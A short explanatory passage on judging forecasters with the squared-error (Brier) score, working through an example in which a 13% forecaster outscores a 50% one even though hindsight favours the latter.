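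A single forecast is a poor basis for judging a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unlikely events a 13% chance and one of them happens. A standard score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. This forecaster scores about 0.09, while someone who said 50% every time scores 0.25. But people will remember the event that happened, and on that one the person who said 50% looks far wiser.
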